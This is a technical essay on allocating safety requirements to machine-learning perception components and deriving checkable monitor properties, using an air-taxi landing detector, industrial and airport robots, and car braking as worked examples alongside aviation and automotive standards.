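Testing is harder than it looks from the tree. To show with 95% confidence that a persistent miss happens in at most 1 of 10,000 cases, engineers need about 30,000 independent approaches to an occupied pad with no persistent miss. Without a monitor, the permitted rate would be 1 in 50,000, and they would need about 150,000 approaches. The monitor reduces the testing of the detector, but engineers also have to show that the monitor catches 80% of persistent misses, which takes at least 14 such misses, all caught. At the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting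 14 misses would take about 140,000 approaches. Engineers can provoke misses instead, but then they have to argue that the provoked misses resemble natural ones.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose a more cautious figure for the model than its measured error rate. Learning theory can give a bound of the form

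true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ),

which holds with probability of at least 1 − δ. H is the set of models that training could have produced, and D is the training data. The extra term allows for the chance that the data made the model look better than it is. Engineers would put the whole right-hand side into the hazard analysis and compare the result with the tolerable hazard rate.

The idea is attractive because it connects the model's statistics to the system's safety target. However, Kaindl and Kramer present it as a vision, and they concede that the bounds then available for deep networks were orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. Such a bound also assumes that the examples in operation come from the same distribution as the training data. It limits the average number of wrong answers, whereas the fault tree requires the probability of a long run of them.

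### One wrong prediction or fifteen

Kaakai and Raffi's argument from single points of failure seems to hold for the air taxi, because the landing logic never acts on a single wrong prediction. The protection from its one-second wait depends on how likely one miss is to follow another.

If the detector misses a visible person in 1% of images and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If the detector has the same accuracy but each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.7%, which is more than 60 million times as high.

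At 15 images a second, a full second of misses is 15 in a row. With the same 90%, the probability of that is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 1 in 440, while the fault tree's limit is 1 in 10,000. Waiting for a second therefore makes the aircraft only about four times safer than acting on a single image. Waiting for three seconds would bring the probability just under 1 in 10,000, but only if every run of misses eventually ends. If 1 worker in 1,000 wears clothing that the network never recognises, waiting longer cannot bring the rate below 1 in 1,000.

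Cima and colleagues describe both patterns. Some errors are isolated quirks of the network, and changing a single pixel may correct them. In a video, these errors should be independent from one image to the next. Other errors occur where the network had little training data or where the task is intrinsically harder, and an error of this kind on one image makes an error on the next more likely. Filters that combine successive images usually rely on errors being uncorrelated, so this second kind makes these filters less effective. Cima and colleagues suggest reducing such errors in training and checking average performance separately in different parts of the operating conditions, because a good overall average can hide poor performance in one part.

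The argument from single points of failure therefore holds for isolated errors but not for persistent ones. All 15 images come from the same camera and go through the same network, so waiting for more images doesn't provide an independent check. If the detector persistently misses someone and no other system detects them, the detector is a single point of failure even with the filter.

For this reason, the last row of the detector's requirement limits misses of a second or longer, and the accuracy figure matters much less. Testers should report how long misses last, with separate results for conditions such as dusk, children, and grey clothing on concrete. The monitor should likewise focus on whatever could make the detector fail for a second or more, because an alarm for every odd image would mostly cause needless diversions.

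### A published allocation

Cima and colleagues include a functional hazard assessment for a system that detects other aircraft with a camera. They consider two uses of it. In one, the system advises a pilot, and in the other it is part of an autonomous aircraft. The main entries are:

| What goes wrong | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The function stops, with a warning, and no other aircraft is a threat | Minor | Minor |
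| The function stops, without a warning, and no other aircraft is a threat | Major | Hazardous |
| The function stops, without a warning, and another aircraft is a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| The function gives misleading output, without a warning | Major, or hazardous if there is a threat | Catastrophic |

The network can be identical in both columns. On the scale for large aeroplanes, each step in severity from major to hazardous to catastrophic makes the permitted failure rate 100 times lower, so a network that is acceptable in one aircraft could be far from acceptable in the other.

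The tolerable types of error also differ between the two aircraft. A false detection mainly causes the air taxi to divert. For the autonomous aircraft, Cima and colleagues classify misleading detections as catastrophic, because an avoidance manoeuvre could pitch the aircraft down close to the ground. Tuning both detectors to report something when in doubt would make the air taxi safer but could make the autonomous aircraft more dangerous.

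Much of the difference between the columns comes from the pilot. The assessment assumes that pilots remain as watchful as they would be without the system. This is a strong assumption, and EASA (2026) itself warns that people may trust AI systems too much. If pilots do start to rely on the detector, the left-hand column moves closer to the right-hand one even if the software does not change. The public version of the report omits the fault tree and the assurance levels for confidentiality. Such omissions are common and make it hard for outsiders to learn how companies divide their targets.

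SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians, is a more open example. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents its safety case according to AMLAS, a method from the University of York in which developers derive the safety requirements on the model from those on the system. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and other artefacts, including a description of the whole system. SMIRK's function is to brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, its operating conditions are rural roads, and the main other safeguard is the driver, who stays in charge. SMIRK exists only in simulation, and its developers stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle, so it shows how to document an allocation but provides no evidence about accidents.

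An allocation can also end with no safety requirement on the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a car whose drivers may take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, which a perception model helps to identify. Under ISO 26262, the team rated unintended activation as "quality management", the class below the lowest safety level, because the driver remains responsible. Yet if the model wrongly accepts a road, drivers may let go of the wheel just when they need to steer. The team also analysed the event under ISO 21448, which covers harm without malfunction, and found that it could cause severe injury and that the remaining risk needed further assessment. They assumed for their example that this risk was too high, and added a requirement for several different ways of sensing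 whether the car is where it should be.

### Can a monitor lower the demands on the model?

Along with the failure rate, aviation engineers allocate a *development assurance level*, which determines how rigorously a team must develop a component. Levels range from A, for components that can contribute to catastrophic failure conditions, down to E, for components whose failure has no effect on safety. The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 is to cover levels only up to C, which normally corresponds to major failure conditions. An air taxi's person detector, whose failure is at least hazardous, would be above that limit unless another part of the design can provide some of the required protection.

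ASTM's run-time assurance standard is meant for this situation. It lets the network remain unassured if an assured monitor and recovery function are in place. Cima and colleagues disagree with this as a general solution. They argue that the network, its filtering and its monitoring for unfamiliar inputs should together have a high assurance level, and that adding a further safety monitor around them should not lower that level. They add that EASA had not recognised the 2017 version of the ASTM standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

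Their reasons are practical. Recovery may be the hardest part of the operation, because stopping is safe for a taxiing aircraft in some places but dangerous on a runway. A monitor may need to be as complex as the network to recognise danger, in which case the effort would be better spent on the network. Switching between functions can produce unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, however frequent, and would not make the network do its job.

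Daedalean had a commercial interest in the view that developers can assure networks directly, but its arguments don't depend on that interest. For the air taxi, the argument about recovery is fairly weak, because climbing away is a well-understood manoeuvre while there is enough height and battery. The argument about the monitor is much stronger, because noticing an overlooked person seems to require a monitor that can find people. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. ASTM warns against using run-time assurance to rescue a bad design, and Cima and colleagues accept that the architecture can be valid where it is feasible, but leave open how much credit it should receive.

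### What the standards ask for

Four sets of documents cover how intended behaviour is allocated to AI models. As of early December 2026, only the set for cars had been published as a standard.

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper | Aviation | Issue 2 published in March 2024; Proposed Issue 03 released in June 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
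| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety of AI systems | Still a draft in June 2026 |

EASA's Concept Paper is most useful for the early steps. It asks developers to describe the intended operation, define the OD, break the system down into functions and define the model's ODD. Issue 2 covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. An air taxi that lands without a pilot would fall under "advanced automation", which only the proposed new issue addresses. EASA (2026) took comments on that issue until 12 August. The Concept Paper is guidance, and the binding rules are to come from a separate process. EASA began that process in November 2025 by proposing detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow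 in 2026.

ED-324/ARP6983 applies from the point where the conventional process allocates a requirement to the model. It requires a functional hazard assessment first, and system-level requirements should then set the model's performance and data quality. Its demands vary with the severity of a failure. It covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has slipped from June 2026 to the end of the year, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. Fateh Kaakai, whose argument about harmless deviations appears above, co-chairs the working group.

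ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the two existing car standards. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it applies when a safety-critical component contains an AI model, especially if engineers can link the risk directly to the model's behaviour. Engineers therefore need the result of an allocation before they can apply it, and they might never apply it to a model that the earlier analysis wrongly rated as harmless. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering the whole life cycle of an AI system.

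ISO/IEC TS 22440 deals with functional safety and AI more generally. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, points to the specification's appendix on AI tools, such as programs that help engineers write or test code. These tools can introduce faults even though they do not run on board.

### If we could specify it, we would not need a model

One objection to allocating requirements to a model is that engineers use machine learning for tasks they cannot write down as rules. If they could say exactly which images contain a person, they would program that rule and not need a network. An allocated requirement would then seem to be either incomplete or unnecessary.

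The industry largely accepts that a model's intended behaviour may be hard to specify fully. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aerospace, rail and car companies, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges. EASA likewise concedes that engineers may be unable to describe a model's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system.

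One reply is that an allocation does not need a full description. The requirement "Report every person on the pad" does not describe pixels, but testers can check it against images that people have labelled with the right answers. Thales adds that the ODD connects this intention with the data by specifying which conditions the images must cover. ED-324/ARP6983 relies on much the same idea when it treats a model's safety as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable errors. Engineers can still trace requirements to tests, though no longer to code.

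Another approach is to limit the consequences and leave the behaviour partly unspecified. "Never descend below 20 m without a valid all-clear" is a precise rule about the aircraft, and it applies whatever the network outputs for an image. The rule is good, but following it requires knowing whether the all-clear is valid, which again requires knowing who is on the pad.

These replies are enough to justify allocating a function, a set of conditions and a failure rate to a model. However, what counts as a correct answer still depends on how the images are annotated. If the requirement says "person" and the annotators leave out a child in a pushchair or a worker half hidden under a tarpaulin, the detector can pass every test and still miss them. The safety engineers who wrote the requirement should therefore write, or at least approve, the annotators' instructions.

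## How does a feared event become a property a monitor can check?

To prevent the aircraft from coming down on somebody, a monitor needs to check a condition that depends on quantities it can measure and becomes false while the aircraft can still climb away. One of the most fully worked-out methods for finding such conditions is the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), which comes from robotics research at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse. Engineers list the hazards and describe what the monitor can measure and do, and a program then searches for rules that prevent the harm.

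### From a hazard to an invariant

The laboratory applied SMOF to a Kuka robot, a mobile platform with an arm that carries boxes around a factory where people also work. A HAZOP of the robot's tasks produced 100 lines with a non-zero severity (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016, *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*). In one, the robot plans the path of its arm without keeping the box level, and parts fall on somebody. In another, the robot holds out its gripper so late that the worker has stopped paying attention, and the gripper hits them.

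The team condensed the 100 lines into 13 *safety invariants*. In 2014, Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, had defined a safety invariant as a necessary and sufficient condition for avoiding a hazardous situation. One of the 13 concerns the arm, which must not extend beyond the platform while the robot is moving fast. If v is the speed and V₀ the limit, the invariant is

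v < V₀ or the arm is folded.

Any state that violates an invariant counts as catastrophic, and the method assumes that the robot cannot recover from it.

Speed and arm position are easy to measure, but many hazards do not correspond to anything a sensor can read. Masson describes this difficulty with the airport robot that measures runway lamps. Its HAZOP covered 1,623 deviations, of which 97 were harmful, and these were grouped into ten hazards. The monitor could address four of them. Operating rules had to address five others, such as the risk that the runway is open to aircraft, and the robot's mechanical design had to address the last one.

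One of the monitor's four hazards was that nobody could clear the robot off the runway if an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The designers first wanted the robot to drive itself off, but this would have required very reliable navigation, motors and battery, and the robot cannot measure its battery charge precisely. They decided instead that the operator would fetch the robot, so the operator has to be able to locate it in the dark. The robot transmits its position, which the team considered trustworthy, so the operator would lose track of it only if the radio link failed. The invariant became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational". A monitor can check this with a clock and a speed sensor.

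The final invariant no longer mentions the runway. It prevents the feared event only if the operator can reach the robot in time, and the monitor has no information about that. Masson says that no method exists for this part of the work, which relies entirely on the engineers' expertise. Mistakes here are also the hardest to notice later, because every later step can correctly implement the wrong invariant. Engineers should therefore record each step of the reasoning along with the result.

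### Leaving time to act

Suppose the feared event is that a mobile robot drives into a person. The invariant is that the distance to the nearest person stays above zero while the robot is moving. The monitor needs an inner limit, as in the ASTM standard, and the size of that limit depends on the robot's stopping distance.

During the delay t before the brakes take hold, the robot continues at speed v and covers v × t. It then brakes at a rate b and covers another v²/2b. The distance must therefore satisfy

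d > v × t + v²/2b.

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 1 m/s², the reaction distance is 0.4 m and the braking distance is 2 m, so the limit is 2.4 m.

In SMOF, the band between the limit and the catastrophe is the *margin*, and the states inside it are *warning states*. When the robot comes within 2.4 m of someone, it has not hurt them yet, but without braking it would hit them 1.2 s later. If it brakes, it stops after 2.2 s, just short of them. Coming within 2.4 m is therefore a precursor of the forbidden event that leaves just enough time to act. It does not prove that a collision was coming, since the person might have stepped aside.

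The 2.4 m is a minimum. Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect and that the brakes perform as calculated, for instance on the steepest slope the robot will meet. A real margin has to allow for the worst case. The airport robot's engineers assumed that pedestrians walk at up to 5 km/h, but the other allowances below are invented.

| Allowance | Extra distance | New limit |
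|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.4 m |
| The scanner measures the distance only 20 times a second | 0.1 m | 2.5 m |
| A reading can be 0.1 m too long | 0.1 m | 2.6 m |
| The person walks towards the robot at 5 km/h | 3.1 m | 5.7 m |

The person's own movement matters more than all the robot's imperfections together. The robot's speed also matters a great deal, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 1 m/s the ideal limit is only 0.7 m, so a slow robot can work close to people. SMOF compares each variable with a fixed threshold, so it cannot directly express a limit that changes with speed. Engineers can instead subtract the stopping distance from the measured distance and compare the result with zero.

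The formula also works vertically. If the air taxi descends at 2 m/s and can slow its descent at 1 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s, it loses 2.4 m before it stops sinking. To stay above a person 2 m tall, it must abort no lower than 4.4 m. From there it takes 2.2 s to touch down, during which somebody can walk 3 m. So as the aircraft passes 4.4 m, the pad and a strip about 3 m wide around it must be empty. The feared event is now a condition on height and distance, which a laser scanner could check without recognising anything as a person.

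Some quantities have no margin. Machin and colleagues point out that a sensor that reports only "folded" or "extended" has no value in between at which to raise an alarm. A sensor that reports only whether somebody is on the pad has the same defect, which is a good reason to measure how far people are from the pad. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* uses the example of a robotic walking frame to set out the conditions under which a margin exists, and offers an alternative when none does.

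### Safety and permissiveness

After setting the margins, engineers divide each variable into ranges. The Kuka robot's speed has three ranges and its arm has two positions, which makes six states. One state is catastrophic, and three are warning states, from which the robot could reach the catastrophic one in a single step.

The monitor has two *interventions*. It can apply the platform's brakes, and it can lock the arm. Each works only under certain preconditions. The brakes keep the speed below the limit only if it has just entered the margin, and the lock only helps while the arm is still folded. A *safety rule* assigns interventions to a warning state, and the rules for one invariant together form a *strategy*. For the arm, SMOF found exactly one:

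| Platform speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | Safe | Safe |
| Within the margin | Warning: lock the arm | Warning: brake |
| At or above the limit | Warning: lock the arm | Catastrophic |

A strategy has to meet two requirements, which SMOF expresses in a logic about possible futures called CTL. In CTL, A means "on every path" and E "on at least one path", while G means "always" and F "eventually". *Safety* is

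AG ¬catastrophe,

which means that no path ever leads to the catastrophic state. Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that never releases the brakes satisfies it. The other requirement is therefore *permissiveness*, which in its strict form is

AG EF s, for every non-catastrophic state s.

Wherever the robot has got to, some path must still lead to each of the harmless states.

Machin and colleagues call safety and permissiveness antagonistic requirements, and the robot's arm is an example of the conflict. When the monitor could only brake, it had to do so whenever the speed entered the margin, even with the arm folded, because the arm might extend at the same moment as the speed crossed the limit. This strategy was safe but not permissive, since the robot could never travel fast, so SMOF reported that no solution existed. With the arm lock added, the robot can travel fast with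 its arm folded and extend its arm when it is slow.

SMOF finds strategies with a *model checker*, a program that examines every reachable state of a model to check whether a formula holds. Each of the Kuka robot's three warning states has four options (do nothing, brake, lock, or brake and lock), which gives 64 candidate strategies. SMOF arranges the candidates in a tree and abandons a branch as soon as it can no longer lead to a solution.

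This is worth doing even for six states, because people make mistakes at that size. The 2016 slides by Masson and colleagues show a strategy for this robot with the interventions swapped, presumably through a copying mistake. It brakes when the arm is folded and locks the arm when it is already extended, so the robot can still reach the catastrophic state by speeding up. Machin and colleagues' third requirement, *validity*, would rule out this strategy because it forbids any intervention whose precondition is false.

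Strict permissiveness is often difficult to keep, and LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* treats this as a common reason for finding no solution. The airport robot must not enter prohibited zones, and the monitor can prevent this only by stopping it completely. The robot then cannot leave the edge of the zone, so strict permissiveness fails. The team settled for a weaker form, EF s, which requires only that every harmless state be reachable from the start. In practice, somebody has to walk out and move the robot. Similarly, an air taxi that switches off automatic landing for the rest of the flight after a single alarm would be permissive only in this weaker sense, and it would need a pilot. Such a monitor can meet every safety requirement and still make the service unworkable.

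The lamps were a harder problem because the robot has to pass its sensor directly over each one to measure it, which puts the robot in the warning states for a collision. A monitor that stopped the robot near every obstacle would stop it at every lamp. The engineers added a laser sensor that distinguishes low obstacles from tall ones, and an intervention that only prevents the robot from turning towards the lamp. The air taxi likewise has to get close to the ground to land, so its monitor needs a finer measurement than height and a milder response than aborting, such as making the taxi hold its height for a few seconds.

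With several obstacles at once, the robot's collision model grew to 94 warning states. Each state had four options, so there were about 4 × 10⁵⁶ candidate strategies. SMOF's thorough search did not finish in a realistic time, and its fast search finished in four minutes without finding a strategy. The team then wrote the rules by hand, and the model checker confirmed that they were safe and strictly permissive. Checking a strategy is much easier than finding one, so the method remains useful for models too large for the search.

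SMOF handles each invariant separately, so the last step is to check that the strategies do not conflict. Masson gives the example of a car that must brake when it is too close to the car in front and accelerate when the car behind is too close. Each rule is sensible alone, but the car cannot obey both in dense traffic.

### Invariants that the monitor could not enforce

The monitor could handle only 7 of the Kuka robot's 13 invariants. Something other than the monitor has to handle an invariant when the monitor cannot measure the danger or do anything about it. Even among the seven, the arm invariant initially had no permissive strategy, and another invariant had no safe strategy.

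The other invariant was that the robot must never tilt a gripped box beyond a certain angle, because parts could fall out. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not control the gripper. It therefore could not prevent the invariant from failing immediately if the gripper closed on a box when the arm was already tilted.

The team explored applying the invariant only outside the storage area, because the industrial partner considered parts dropped inside it less dangerous, as they would not fall far. It also explored letting the monitor lock the gripper while the arm is tilted, and with this addition SMOF found a strategy for the original invariant. Locking the gripper is clearly better for safety but takes more work, since the lock must be as reliable as the rest of the monitor. Relaxing the invariant takes almost no work but changes what counts as harm. The people who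 drew up the list of feared events should make that decision, even if the monitoring team is short of time.

### Writing the property down

"Keep your distance" has to become something a computer can evaluate. One option is temporal logic, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The braking property is

□ (v > 0 → d > 0.2v + v²/2).

The property requires that, whenever the robot is moving, the distance exceeds the stopping distance. A violation triggers the brakes. The property then stays violated until the robot has stopped, because the stopping-distance formula still includes a delay that has already passed. This is harmless because the monitor should keep braking anyway.

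In the simplest such language, linear temporal logic (LTL), the basic elements are statements that are either true or false. Engineers would have to do the arithmetic elsewhere and write only □ far_enough. Schirmer objects that this hides the thresholds that ought to be part of the monitor's description. Signal temporal logic accepts numbers directly. So do stream languages such as RTLola, in which each sensor supplies a sequence of values, and the engineer defines new sequences from them:

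```
input distance: Float64
input speed: Float64
output stopping := 0.2 * speed + speed * speed / 2.0
output readings @10Hz := distance.aggregate(over: 100ms, using: count)
trigger speed > 0.0 && distance <= stopping "Too close: brake"
trigger readings == 0 "No distance reading: brake"
```

The last trigger, which treats missing data as a danger, has no counterpart in the logical formula. Without it, if the scanner fails, no new distances arrive, the comparison never runs, and the monitor does not react while the robot drives on. The scanner can stop sending data for up to 0.2 s before this trigger fires. The robot travels 0.4 m in that time, and the margin has to cover that distance too.

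Engineers could write the same checks in an ordinary programming language. Schirmer compares the two approaches using the requirement that after a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within one second. This requirement takes three lines of RTLola, or about 40 lines of handwritten pseudocode with a separate timer running in parallel. The pseudocode also overwrites its result at every reading, so it wrongly reports a violation if the aircraft climbs as commanded and then levels off before the second ends.

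A tool can automatically generate the monitor from an RTLola specification and calculate in advance how much memory it will need. Knowing the memory requirement in advance matters on an aircraft, but it restricts what engineers can specify. A monitor can update an average with each new value, but it has to store all the values to compute a median. A specification that starts a timer for every person near the pad must limit the number of people it tracks. Schirmer concedes that the tools are mostly academic, that no single language covers every type of property, and that engineers rarely learn any of them in their training.

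### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

A monitor has only the record of the run so far, and some properties can never fail on such a record, however badly the run is going.

Logicians distinguish *safety properties* (something bad never happens) from *liveness properties* (something good eventually happens). If a run violates a safety property, the violation has definitely occurred by some point in the run. Liveness violations have no such point, because the good thing could still happen later.

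Schirmer describes what a monitor can conclude in terms of *prefixes*, meaning the beginnings of runs. A prefix is good if every possible continuation satisfies the property, and bad if every continuation violates it. It is ugly if no continuation will ever settle the matter either way. A property is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. Four properties show the differences:

| Property | Can the monitor report a violation? | Can it confirm the property? |
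|---|---|---|
| The robot always keeps its stopping distance | Yes, at the first breach | No |
| A person is eventually detected | No | Yes, at the first detection |
| Every person who appears is eventually detected | No | No |
| Every person who appears is detected within one second | Yes, when the second is up | No |

"A person is eventually detected" is monitorable by this definition, since a detection would settle it, but it is useless for safety. Even when the aircraft is one metre above somebody's head, the detector could still find them a moment later, so there is no reason to raise an alarm. "Every person who appears is eventually detected" is worse, because the next person might be missed even after a hundred successful detections, and all its prefixes are ugly.

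A deadline solves this part of the problem. If somebody appears and a second passes without a detection, the prefix is bad and the monitor can act. The monitor also needs a signal that somebody has appeared, which may require perception of its own. Some monitors give in-between verdicts, such as "presumably false" while a person has not yet been detected. But someone still has to decide how long such a verdict can stand before the aircraft acts on it, which amounts to setting a deadline.

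The margin determines how long the deadline can be. If a mechanic steps onto the pad when the air taxi is at 12 m, the aircraft has 3.8 s before it reaches 4.4 m, the last height from which it can abort, so a one-second deadline is short enough. If the mechanic steps onto the pad when the aircraft is at 6 m, only 0.8 s remains, and the monitor could meet its specification and still react too late. With a one-second deadline, the property protects people only if they step onto the pad while the aircraft is above 6.4 m. Below that height, the warning has to come from the strip around the pad.

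A monitor cannot check permissiveness either. AG EF s describes paths the robot could take, but a monitor observes only the path the robot does take. Engineers have to establish permissiveness at the design stage, which is another reason to use a model checker.

### Five levels of property

Aviation standards distinguish three levels: items, systems and the aircraft as a whole. Schirmer adds two higher levels for autonomous aircraft, the mission and the operation. The air taxi's properties in the last column are invented.

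| Level | What the monitor checks | Schirmer's example | For the air taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A single element, such as a sensor | The laser sensor produces at least one valid measurement every second | The camera delivers 15 images a second |
| System | Several related items | Laser and camera data reach the perception module no more than 100 ms apart | The altimeter and the laser scanner agree on the height |
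| Aircraft | The outputs of several systems | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second | After an abort, the aircraft stops sinking within 2.4 m |
| Mission | Whether the aircraft can still achieve its objective | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G | Before each approach, the battery holds enough charge to divert |
| Operation | Limits that apply to every mission | An emergency landing site is always within one kilometre | The aircraft lands only at vertiports that report a locked gate |

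On a conventional flight, the crew and the airline decide whether there is enough fuel to continue and whether the destination is still suitable. An autonomous aircraft has nobody on board to make these decisions, so someone has to write the criteria for them as properties. Schirmer adds the extra levels because such limits become increasingly critical to the safety argument. A monitor that only checks behaviour during landing would not detect, for instance, that the battery is too low to divert. A monitor that checks the mission-level property detects this before the approach begins.

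The levels also help to organise the assumptions behind an invariant. The rule about the pad and the strip around it is an aircraft-level property. It assumes that the scanner works, which an item-level property can check, and that the height reading is correct, which a system-level property can check by comparing two sources. The fault tree for the air taxi assumes that people are on the pad in only 1 of 1,000 approaches, and the operation-level property about the gate helps to check this. Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect. On a real aircraft, continuous checks at the lower levels have to justify that assumption.

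However, Schirmer's hierarchy does not help with completeness. It classifies properties, but a team can write properties for all five levels and still miss an essential one.

### Drafting properties automatically

SMOF automates the last step of the derivation, from invariants to rules, but people must supply the invariants. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* likewise derives its rules for cars from a hazard and risk analysis, which considers the vehicle's operating mode and surroundings.

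Other tools try to generate the invariants. Masson describes one that infers them from records of a system in operation. It found, for example, that a drone can land only if the platform is horizontal. Producing the records requires extensive testing. A more serious weakness is that they show only what has happened, not what must happen. If nobody walked onto the pad during the test flights, the tool could infer that the pad is always empty below 20 m, and a monitor built on that invariant would have no response for the mechanic.

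Language models can start from the written requirements instead. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, expect them to extract requirements from documents, translate domain knowledge into formal statements and point out missing assumptions. They regard the models as assistants whose drafts need independent checks. They list five, and for the air taxi each could catch a different mistake:

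| Check on the draft | A mistake it could catch |
|---|---|
| Correct syntax | A bracket is missing |
| Consistent types | The formula compares a height with a speed |
| Satisfiability | The aircraft must stay above 20 m and also land |
| Traceability to requirements | A feared event has no property, or a property has no feared event |
| Agreement with observed behaviour | The alarm goes off on every normal landing |

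The paper is a research agenda, so it supports these checks with argument rather than measured error rates. The right tools can run the first three checks automatically. Checking traceability and agreement with observed behaviour takes more judgement, because a monitor whose output conflicts with recorded flights may be wrong or may have detected a real problem.

A draft can pass all five and still mean the wrong thing. Suppose the requirement is that the aircraft must abort if somebody is on the pad, and the model writes

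□ (abort → person on pad)

in place of

□ (person on pad → abort).

A monitor built from the draft would raise an alarm when the aircraft aborts as a precaution and stay silent when it lands on somebody, even though the draft has correct syntax and types, is satisfiable, and traces to the right requirement. The draft also agrees with the recorded flights if every abort in them happened because of a person.

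Numbers are another likely source of mistakes. If the requirement is that the aircraft must react "promptly", a model may write "within one second" because that is a plausible figure. The requirement doesn't contain the right figure, which depends on the rate of descent, the delay and the height from which the aircraft can still climb away. The draft should leave the number open until an engineer has calculated it.

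An easy safeguard for both cases is to write a few short imaginary flights with known verdicts before asking for the formula. In one, a mechanic steps onto the pad when the aircraft is at 12 m, and the aircraft lands anyway. If the drafted monitor raises no alarm on that flight, the draft is wrong, and even someone who can't read temporal logic can see that.

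## What if the property cannot be observed without the model?

Height, speed and distance are easy to monitor because sensors measure them directly, but no sensor does this for whether somebody is on the landing pad. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and no simple rule about those numbers separates a crouching worker from a shadow. That takes a trained detector, which is the component the monitor is supposed to check.

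Ferreira and colleagues describe the same problem in a car's emergency braking system. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures the distance to both but cannot tell them apart, so a monitor that relied on the laser alone would have to stop the car for everything, which would be safe but make the car nearly useless in traffic. A monitor also cannot apply a threshold to raw pixels, because no brightness or colour value indicates that a collision is coming. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers have to restate the system's safety objective in terms of the model's inputs, internal activations or outputs.

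Safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough, have a similar gap. *The Missing Link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template that formally links claims about a vehicle to claims about its perception component. Engineers still have to work out what to claim about the component, and they can do that in several ways.

### When does a wrong answer do harm?

A wrong answer is dangerous only in some states of the system. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, find these states by simulating the system with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and one always wrong.

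Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian who needs another 3 s to finish crossing the road. The brakes take hold after 0.2 s and slow the car at 5 m/s², so it needs 12 m to stop. Without braking, it covers 30 m before the pedestrian is out of the way.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Classifier always right | Classifier always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 m | Collision | Collision |
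| 12 to 30 m | The car stops in time | Collision |
| More than 30 m | The car stops in time | The pedestrian has crossed before the car arrives |

The classifier makes a difference only between 12 and 30 m, which Dreossi and colleagues call the *region of uncertainty*. Their program samples images from this region to find ones that the real classifier gets wrong, then tests whether each mistake makes the car crash in the full simulation. If none does, the program revises the region and tries again until it finds a crash or runs out of computing time. The search can therefore find dangerous errors but can't show that there are none.

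The method is for finding bugs before deployment, but a monitor could use the same region to decide how strict to be. It could ignore a doubtful classification at 50 m, but should brake in response to one at 20 m. Ferreira and colleagues recommend this kind of use and say that nobody had yet explored it for monitoring machine learning.

The method needs a simulator that reproduces how the car, its brakes and the people around it behave. If real pedestrians take 4 s to cross, longer than in the simulator, the region actually extends to 40 m, and the monitor would ignore a fatal missed detection at 35 m.

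Two extreme classifiers may also not reveal every danger. Suppose the air taxi's pad is empty. A perfect detector lets the aircraft land, and a detector that always reports a person makes it divert. Both outcomes are safe if the battery is full. But a detector that keeps changing its answer could make the aircraft start and abandon approaches until it has too little charge to divert.

Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, searches for dangerous combinations of scenario and model output instead of comparing two extremes. In a case study on a self-driving car, this search was more effective and more efficient than a standard genetic algorithm. Sharifi also treats the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations as probabilistic, because simulated pedestrians move at random, so the same combination can end in a collision in one run and not in the next.

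### Ranking errors by their consequences

The type of error matters as well as the moment. Ferreira and colleagues describe a method by Rick Salay and others called *Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis* (CFMEA). Analysts go through the ways in which a classifier can confuse one class with another, work out what the vehicle would do in each case, and assess how severe the result would be. For the air taxi, part of such an analysis might look like this:

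| On the pad | Detector reports | Aircraft's response | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child | An adult | Aborts | None |
| Baggage | A person | Aborts | A needless diversion |
| A person | Baggage | Lands, because the logic only aborts for people | Death or serious injury |
| A person | Nothing | Lands | Death or serious injury |

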